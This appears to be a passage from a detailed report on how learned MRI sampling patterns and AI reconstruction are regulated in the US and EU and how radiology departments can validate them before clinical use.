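Five radiologists rated 152 images from 41 patients. They compared the AI reconstruction of each image with a simpler one, and the AI version's median score was the highest possible in every category. But both reconstructions came from the same measurements. If the new sequence had failed to record a lesion, the lesion would have been missing from both, and the radiologists could not have noticed. A company that used this study design for a learned sampling pattern would test the reconstruction but not the pattern.

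All three companies used an earlier version of their own product as the predicate. None of them mentions a learned pattern in its summary, although the phrase "highly under-sampled" would fit one. Companies don't have to publish their masks, so this omission is weak evidence that the products don't use learned patterns.

### When does a new pattern need a new submission?

A company must file a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In the FDA's MRI examples, a new sequence that reduces metal artefacts would generally need a submission, while changes to a cleared sequence that don't affect its intended use generally would not. The FDA gives no example for a learned pattern, so the answers below are inferences from these rules and from what companies have done.

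| Change to a cleared scanner | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|
| Learned line mask with the same R, contrast and reconstruction | Probably not, if tests show no significant effect |
| Learned mask with a new network and a much higher R | Probably; GE filed one to extend Sonic DL to 3D scans |
| Learned curve in place of straight lines | Probably, because the timing, artefacts and reconstruction all change |
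| Learned pattern for detecting a named disease | Almost certainly, probably with a clinical study |

The company first decides whether a change needs a regulatory filing. Even if it files nothing, it must review and document the change, but the public may never see that record. A learned mask could therefore enter a product as a routine adjustment. This is reasonable if the mask differs only slightly from the old one, but two masks with the same acceleration factor R can leave very different gaps in the sampled data, so their images may not be similar.

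The FDA cleared Hyperfine's modified sequences 22 days after receiving the submission, while AIR Recon DL, which had new networks, took 146 days. Hyperfine hadn't changed its reconstruction networks, but it tested them again on images from the new software in case their performance had drifted. A company that kept its network and changed only the sampling pattern would need the same check.

### Updates that the FDA clears in advance

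A company can retrain a learned sampling pattern whenever it has more scans, so it may want to update the pattern often. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a company include a predetermined change control plan in its submission to the FDA. The plan describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA clears the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again.

The FDA (2025) cleared such a plan for MuscleView 2.0, software that outlines muscles, bones and fat on MRI scans. The software comes under the same regulation as scanners, although it doesn't control the scan. The plan lets its maker, Springbok, retrain the network on more data, adjust settings within fixed bounds and add people to a reference group. For each change, the plan lists a test, the risks and how to reduce them. If Springbok departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect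 safety or effectiveness, it must file a new 510(k).

A plan for a learned pattern could follow the same structure:

| Planned change | Limits | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the mask and network on more scans | Same body part, contrast and R | Detection of inserted lesions of several sizes in scans kept out of training |
| Fit the mask to another coil | A coil already cleared for the scanner | Real scans of a phantom and volunteers |
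| Add masks to a scan-adaptive collection | Same number of central lines and same maximum gap | A phantom scan with every new mask |

A company should compare each new version with the one the FDA originally cleared. If it compared each update only with the previous one and allowed AUROC to fall by 0.02 each time, five updates could lower AUROC by 0.10 without failing a test. Springbok's plan compares retrained networks with the original. This approach would suit small changes best. Raising the acceleration from R = 4 to R = 8, or switching from sampling along lines to sampling along curves, would be hard to describe as an update.

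### Testing a pattern that differs for each patient

A scan-adaptive method may use a new mask for every patient without any change to the device. The software that chooses the mask stays the same, much as an automatic exposure control on an X-ray machine chooses a different setting for each patient. The company would therefore need to show that the method of choosing works, and could do so in four steps:

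1. Set rules that every mask must obey, such as a minimum number of central lines and a maximum gap, and have the scanner reject any mask that breaks them. If the masks come from a fixed collection, run them all on a phantom. For 130 masks at 20 seconds each, this would take about 45 minutes.
2. Give the software bad early data, for example from a patient who moved or has a metal implant. It should fall back on a fixed mask that the company has already tested.
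3. Insert synthetic lesions into complete raw scans before the software chooses the masks, because a lesion might affect the choice. Then compare detection with the adaptive mask and the best fixed one, and report the worst patients as well as the average.
4. Run the method on consecutive patients. If none of 300 has an unusable scan, the true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent (the upper 95 per cent limit is about 3/300).

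The last step covers only failures that someone can see. For missed lesions, the company would still need readers and an independent diagnosis.

### Running a learned pattern in research

A hospital doesn't need a 510(k) to test a pattern in a study, but it must follow the US rules for investigational devices, 21 CFR Part 812. For a significant-risk study, researchers need approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, the committee that protects research participants. Other device studies need only the board's approval. Participants must give informed consent, and researchers must monitor the study and keep records.

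Under the FDA's separate criteria for MRI, a study counts as significant risk if the main field exceeds 8 tesla (for anyone older than one month), the whole-body SAR exceeds 4 watts per kilogram, the gradients cause severe discomfort or painful stimulation, or the noise exceeds 99 A-weighted decibels with hearing protection in place. A learned mask on an ordinary 3-tesla scanner would normally stay well within these limits.

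Running a new sampling pattern puts energy into the body, unlike deleting lines from existing scans, so it can't use the exemption in Part 812 for some non-invasive diagnostic tests. The physical risk may be tiny, but a wrong diagnosis could harm the patient. The simplest safeguard is to run the standard scan as well and base the diagnosis on that.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), an MRI scanner is normally in class IIa because it is a diagnostic device that puts energy into the body. Software that controls a scanner takes the scanner's class, and standalone software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher. The manufacturer of any of these products needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the product's documentation and the company's quality system. The MDR also requires a clinical evaluation, which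 can rest partly on published data or on data from an equivalent device.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. The provider must then manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documents and logs, provide instructions, allow human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure.

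Whether a learned pattern counts as AI depends on how it works. A fixed mask is probably not an AI system by itself, because on the scanner it is only a list of lines to acquire and infers nothing from the patient's data. The reconstruction network is an AI system, and software that chooses a mask from data acquired early in the scan most likely is too. The evidence for a fixed mask would still matter under the MDR, which covers the whole scanner.

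These high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. The standards that would help companies comply are also late, and as of October the EU had published only one, on quality management.

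The amendment may also remove some overlap between the AI Act and product law. A new paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Until it does, a company developing a scan-adaptive method can't know exactly which documents it will need.

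Medical devices nearly got a larger exemption. In March 2026, the Parliament voted to move the list of product laws that includes the MDR to a part of the Act where most duties don't apply directly, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The final law did this for machinery instead, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

The EU is also reforming the MDR itself. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would relax the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). It was still under negotiation in autumn 2026.

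The EU's MDR lets a hospital make and use its own device under certain conditions, for example that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and that the hospital doesn't supply the device to others. A hospital physicist could in principle use this rule for a homemade sequence, but would have to document its safety and performance. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, though the ordinary rules on ethics and clinical studies still apply.

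The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, which has its own device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since 2020, Japan has had a scheme, IDATEN, for agreeing planned changes to devices in advance.

### Does substantial equivalence ask too little?

The first argument for stricter rules is that image quality may be an inadequate endpoint. In both of GE's summaries, "the primary question of safety and effectiveness is that of image quality." But in the prostate study by van Lohuizen and colleagues, image ratings rose at R = 3 while the average AUROC fell. Sonic DL's first reader study included 48 patients with a mixture of conditions, too few to detect a modest loss for any one disease.

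Another concern is that small losses could add up when each new version is compared with an earlier one. This concern is weaker for Sonic DL because, although GE named an older Sonic DL as the predicate, it ran its tests against parallel imaging with compressed sensing.

The opposing argument is that a full diagnostic trial for every setting would be impossible. GE recommends accelerations for 14 combinations of body part and field strength. If each needed about 1,050 patients, the number in the earlier example with a margin of 5 points of sensitivity, the trials would require 14,700 people, each scanned twice. The company would probably have replaced the network before the trials finished. Manufacturers have introduced hand-designed sequences for decades without such trials, and it would be odd to require them for a learned line mask that differs only slightly from a conventional one. Delay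 would also keep patients in the scanner longer, giving them more time to move.

Europe is having a similar argument about the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the 2026 amendment gave more time but left the excessive demands on high-risk AI in place. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona also wanted a simpler framework for AI in healthcare (RAPS, *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*). By contrast, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the MDR reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the warning may still be correct.

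Much of the disagreement depends on whether a radiologist would notice a failure. If a new pattern makes an image noisy or streaky, staff can see the problem and repeat the scan, so light checks before sale may be enough. If a network fills in missing k-space data in a way that produces plausible but false anatomy, nobody can tell from the image. This risk grows with the acceleration factor R and with how much the reconstruction relies on its training data.

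That suggests the evidence should be proportional to the risk. A company with a new line mask at an unchanged R could insert small lesions into raw data and publish detection rates by size and contrast. GE already runs similar tests, but its summary for Sonic DL includes few of the numbers behind its conclusions. For a large increase in R, the company could add a reader study of the one or two findings most likely to disappear, such as partial tendon tears or small infarcts, with an independent diagnosis for each patient. This would take hundreds of patients instead of thousands, but it would still miss worse detection of any disease the company didn't test.

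## What does a radiology department check before adopting one?

Even after a regulator clears a faster scan, it reaches patients only if a radiology department adds it to a protocol. Outside bodies do little to check how well that protocol works in the department's own patients, so the department has to test it itself.

### Who changes a protocol, and what the scanner allows

Practice varies, but the radiologists who read a given body part usually decide which scans they need. A medical physicist or senior technologist then sets up the protocol on the console, sometimes with help from the manufacturer. The technologists who will operate the scanner should also have a say, because they see which patients struggle and how often a scan needs repeating.

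Radiology staff normally can't enter a published sampling pattern into a clinical scanner, because the console usually has no place to enter a list of lines to measure. They can change settings such as the field of view, resolution and acceleration factor, and the manufacturer's software uses these to calculate which lines to measure. Changing that calculation requires writing code in the manufacturer's programming environment, such as IDEA for Siemens scanners or EPIC for GE, normally under a research agreement.

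A published mask also fits only the settings its designers trained it on. Suppose they used 320 lines and a 240 mm field of view, and a technologist widens the field to 280 mm for a larger patient. Neighbouring lines then lie 14 per cent closer together in k-space, so the mask's central block covers 14 per cent less of the centre than it did in training. Keeping the same resolution would take 373 lines, and the mask doesn't specify which of the extra 53 to sample.

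The scanner also needs reconstruction software that works with the pattern. Siemens has a feature called Open Recon for running outside reconstruction software, which the operator picks from a list on the console (Siemens Healthineers, 2022). But only software that Siemens has signed and released can add clinical reconstructions. According to Siemens Healthineers' *Open MAGNETOM Community* page, the system automatically labels the output of any other software as not for diagnostic use. A hospital physicist who used a learned pattern with a homemade network would therefore get research images.

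### Open sequence platforms

Pulseq, the open format that Schilt used to run a BJORK pattern on a Siemens scanner, gets around some of this. The designer writes a plain-text file that lists every radio pulse, gradient and readout in order, which makes it easy to specify a learned mask or curve and the order of the lines. A separate interpreter program on each scanner reads the file and runs it.

*A Vendor-Neutral Functional MRI Acquisition Protocol for Multi-Site Studies* lists interpreters for Siemens, GE, Philips, United Imaging and Canon scanners. Manufacturers treat a Pulseq scan like any other custom research sequence, so each scanner needs an active research licence. United Imaging's *Pulseq on UIH MR* page, for example, offers the interpreter only to sites that sign a research collaboration agreement. The paper also describes several gaps that would matter in a clinic:

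| Gap | Consequence for a learned pattern |
|---|---|
| The operator can move and rotate the field of view, but changing the matrix or acceleration takes a new file | Technologists can't adapt the scan to an unusually large or small patient |
| The Siemens and GE interpreters that the team tested can't change a sequence while it runs | A scan-adaptive method can't choose its later lines from the early ones |
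| The team reconstructs images on a separate computer | Nobody can check the images while the patient is still in the scanner |
| Manufacturers use different sign conventions | An error could swap left and right or excite the wrong slice |

Mackner, Schaten and colleagues (2026), in *BART Online Open-Source Sequence Toolbox for Computational MRI*, consider the first gap an obstacle to clinical studies. Their software computes each block of the sequence just before the scanner plays it, so the operator can change settings at the console. They tested it on one Siemens scanner with a phantom and one healthy volunteer. They found that moving the field of view off-centre in a radial Pulseq scan introduced phase errors, which they traced to a delay of about 4.6 microseconds and had to correct afterwards. Knees and shoulders often lie off-centre, so a learned curve would need the same check.

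Siemens engineers are working on the second gap. *Sequence Description Language* (Kluge and Forman, 2025) describes running sequences from outside the scanner over a network, without installing programs on it. The existing version of this approach limited the length of a sequence and couldn't react to events during the scan. The new language is meant to address these limits.

The platform closest to clinical use in Europe is probably gammaSTAR, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine MEVIS in Bremen. It is not open source, but operators can adjust its sequences at the scanner. *Accelerate and Optimize MRI Examinations*, a March 2026 release from the institute, describes SpinIt, an 18-month project to turn research sequences into approved medical devices through a certified Siemens interface. The team simulates each sequence to check, among other things, that left and right are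 correct. It plans to certify the sequence and its reconstruction together, because an error in either could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

The FDA has cleared at least one third-party MRI system, HeartVista's RTHawk, which runs on its own workstation beside the scanner console and was first cleared in 2014 (HeartVista, *510(k) Summary*, 2014). The later summary in Innolitics' *RTHawk, HeartVista Cardiac Package* (2021) covers a set of heart scans, many of them spiral, for GE and Siemens machines, and the supporting evidence was bench testing. Nora-Josefin Breutigam, who manages quality for the project, says that no third-party MRI sequence has ever been approved independently of the scanner's manufacturer, but Breutigam may have meant in Europe, or sequences that run inside the manufacturer's own software.

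RTHawk sets a precedent for an outside company bringing non-Cartesian scans into US clinics. But its clearance lists the compatible scanner software versions, so a hospital that upgrades its scanner software has to check that the new version is on the list.

### What accreditation covers

The American College of Radiology (ACR) accredits MRI facilities in the United States. Part of its test uses a phantom, a plastic cylinder filled with salt solution that contains structures for measuring scanner performance. ACR's *Large/Medium Phantom Testing* instructions, revised in February 2026, require two scans with settings that ACR prescribes and two with the facility's own routine brain protocol. Facilities may not use AI reconstruction for the prescribed scans. The prescribed scans would not test a learned pattern anyway, since one of them is a slow spin-echo scan that takes almost nine minutes.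 The phantom test would therefore cover a learned pattern only if the department used it for routine brain imaging, and would not cover one used only for knees.

ACR also reviews real examinations, but only two to seven per scanner, all chosen by the facility. According to ACR's *Clinical Image Testing* page, the facility can choose the type of sequence, but an examination fails if a required scan is missing. Reviewers look for artefacts, including smoothing so heavy that it hides anatomy. They would probably catch a sampling pattern that blurred every image, but a few hand-picked cases can't reveal a pattern that hides a small lesion in one patient out of 50.

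A sparse sampling pattern can pass the resolution rules without measuring at the required resolution. ACR calculates pixel size by dividing the field of view by the number of phase-encoding steps, ignoring interpolation. Manufacturers normally count skipped lines as part of the matrix, so the number on the console can overstate what the scanner measured. PI-RADS, the international standard for prostate MRI, sets a maximum pixel size of 0.4 by 0.7 mm for T2-weighted images, with slices no thicker than 3 mm. A prostate scan with a 180 mm field of view and a 260-line matrix meets the pixel limit in the phase-encoding direction, with a nominal size of 0.69 mm. But if a learned mask measures nothing beyond line 98 on either side of the centre, the data only support about 0.92 mm, and any finer detail comes from the network. A physicist can check this by asking the manufacturer for the outermost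 measured line.

ACR requires a physicist to test a new scanner before it images patients, and technologists to test it weekly after that, according to its *Quality Control* page. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) standard has a similar rule for new systems. A learned pattern delivered in a software update is not a new scanner, so these rules probably wouldn't require a department to test it before use.

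### Guidance on AI

In 2026, ACR's Council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the parameter, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), departments should have a governance group, keep an inventory of AI tools and their versions, test tools locally before use, monitor them for declining performance, and set rules for when to stop using them. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026) reports that in May the Council also backed developing an accreditation programme for imaging AI.

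The draft that ACR put to its Council leaves out AI used for image acquisition or reconstruction, and gives MRI acceleration as an example. It mainly covers software that detects or measures disease, and the monitoring that goes with it would not transfer easily to MRI acceleration. ACR's registry, Assess-AI, compares an AI tool's output with labels that software extracts from the radiologists' reports. That works for a tool that flags brain bleeds, but if a reconstruction network erased a bleed from the image, the radiologist would report a normal scan and the registry would show no disagreement.

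The general approach to adopting radiology AI still applies. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes four phases: validation on the hospital's own data, a limited then full roll-out, an assessment of the tool's value, and ongoing monitoring. For reconstruction, the monitoring has to use something other than radiology reports.

### Failure modes that users should know

The clearest warning to users comes from FDA staff writing in a personal capacity. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) added a simulated lesion to a fastMRI brain scan and reconstructed it conventionally and with a U-Net. Both images showed the lesion at R = 4, but neither did at R = 8. The conventional R = 8 image was so poor that a radiologist would distrust it, while the U-Net image looked good enough for diagnosis. The U-Net image also had a lower error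 than the conventional R = 4 image, which still showed the lesion.

A clinical CT study described by Delfino and colleagues shows the same pattern in patients, though it is only one example. Three readers rated low-dose CT scans with AI reconstruction slightly higher than standard-dose scans, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. They found 159 of 161 liver metastases on the standard scans but 136 on the AI scans. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction together, so some of the missed metastases may be due to the lower dose.

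In another case they cite, a neural network's images of a 30-year-old man's hip showed cartilage damage that he didn't have. They mainly advise that radiologists need to know when AI has reconstructed an image, and should not assume that a product with general clearance has been tested for the task at hand. They also warn that a more detailed image does not prove that the scanner measured more.

### A local acceptance test

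The test below is for one body part, scanned with a cleared protocol that uses a learned line mask. It combines the ACR's steps for other AI tools with reader-study findings on small lesions. The numbers are suggestions.

Before anyone scans a patient, the governance group should write down what would count as failure and who can withdraw the protocol. It should also check that the regulatory clearance covers the department's coils, scanner software and intended acceleration.

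The physicist then scans a phantom with the old and new protocols, with each coil and at the smallest and largest fields of view that the technologists use. The physicist should compare geometric accuracy, slice position and the number of visible faint discs. An oil capsule taped to one side of the phantom will reveal a left-right swap. A network trained on anatomy may reconstruct a phantom badly, so the physicist should also reconstruct the same data conventionally if the software allows it. A fault that appears in both images probably comes from the acquisition, while one that appears only in the AI image probably comes from the network.

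Next, about 100 consecutive patients are scanned with both the old and new protocols in one visit, in random order, and radiologists make the diagnosis from the old scan. If the new protocol takes five and a half minutes, this adds about nine hours of scanner time. A problem that affects 5 per cent of patients would almost certainly appear at least once, and one that affects 1 per cent would have a 63 per cent chance of appearing. This part of the test is meant to find gross failures and can't show diagnostic equivalence, which takes hundreds of patients with the disease.

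Few consecutive patients will have the lesions most easily lost in the images, so the department should look for such cases separately. It can search old reports for patients with these lesions and invite them to have both scans at their next follow-up.

| Body part | Lesions that must stay visible | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Infarcts under about 6 mm, microhaemorrhages | Losing one barely changes PSNR |
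| Knee | Shallow cartilage defects, small meniscal tears | Agreement on accelerated scans was lowest for cartilage |
| Shoulder | Partial tears of the rotator cuff | Readers' confidence fell as acceleration rose |
| Prostate | Small cancers that show mainly on T2-weighted images | Average AUROC fell when readers had only these images |

Two radiologists should read the old and new scans weeks apart and record whether they can see each lesion, rather than rate the image. If they see all 30 lesions in a sample on the new scans, the true rate of lost lesions is probably below 10 per cent. That is a weak guarantee. Few departments could collect many more cases on their own, but hospitals with the same scanner could pool theirs.

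When the new protocol goes live, the old one should stay on the console as a fallback for patients with implants or scans with obvious artefacts. Image appearance can't be the only trigger for the fallback, because Delfino and colleagues' R = 8 image looked fine. The choice of protocol should also depend on the reason for the scan. If the new protocol did badly on small infarcts, for example, patients with a suspected small stroke should have the old one from the start.

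Technologists should log every repeat and its cause. If the department does 200 of these scans a month and repeated 10 per cent of them under the old protocol, it should expect about 20 repeats a month, with most months falling between 12 and 28 by chance. Thirty or more would be a reason to investigate.

Software updates need their own check. *A Vendor-Neutral Functional MRI Acquisition Protocol for Multi-Site Studies* cites a case in which a scanner upgrade changed the flip angles (how far the radio pulses tip the tissue's magnetisation, which affects contrast), and notes that users can't go back to an earlier software version. An update could therefore alter the fallback protocol too. The physicist should save raw data from about 20 patients during the first test and reconstruct them again after each update to check the network. Checking the acquisition requires a new phantom scan, because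 the stored data come from the old sequence. The quality-control method of White and colleagues could flag smaller changes.

The department should also retest any AI tools that read these images, since the tools may perform differently on images made with the new sampling pattern. For at least a year, someone should compare the MRI reports with surgery and biopsy results, which don't depend on the reconstruction.

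### Reasons for and against

Throughput is the strongest commercial argument for a learned pattern, but the gain depends on what the department already has. With 30-minute appointments, a scanner can handle 16 patients in eight hours. Johnson and colleagues saved four and a half minutes on each knee exam using AI reconstruction and a conventional pattern, which would make room for 18 or 19 patients if the department shortened its appointments. A learned pattern that raised R from 4 to 6 would increase that only to about 20.

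Patients in pain or with claustrophobia benefit from any shorter scan, even if the schedule doesn't change. But if staff have to fall back on a slow scan after a fast one, the two together take longer than the slow one alone.

The main clinical argument against switching is that new scans may be hard to compare with earlier ones. A patient with multiple sclerosis may have ten years of images, and a new pattern could make an old lesion look larger or fainter when the disease hasn't changed. Scanning the patient with both protocols at the first visit after the switch helps the radiologist compare the old and new images. Open sequences could eventually make scans more comparable in hospitals with scanners from several manufacturers. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes a test in which the same Pulseq diffusion sequence, run on two manufacturers' scanners, gave measurements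 2.5 times as reproducible in phantoms as the manufacturers' own sequences.

Radiologists can trust AI images too little or too much. Some of Johnson's colleagues disliked AI images that looked too smooth, while the readers in the CT study preferred images that hid metastases. Showing radiologists the department's own paired scans, including the failures, would give them a better basis for deciding whether to trust the images.

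Legal responsibility makes departments cautious. According to ACR's draft, practices and their physicians ultimately bear the liability for care that involves AI. The draft doesn't cover reconstruction, but a department could hardly count on more protection there. Records from the acceptance test would help show that the department had acted carefully. Each image should also be stored with the versions of the sampling pattern and network and, for scan-adaptive methods, the mask itself. Otherwise, if someone discovers a missed lesion three years later, nobody will be able to work out which lines the scanner measured.
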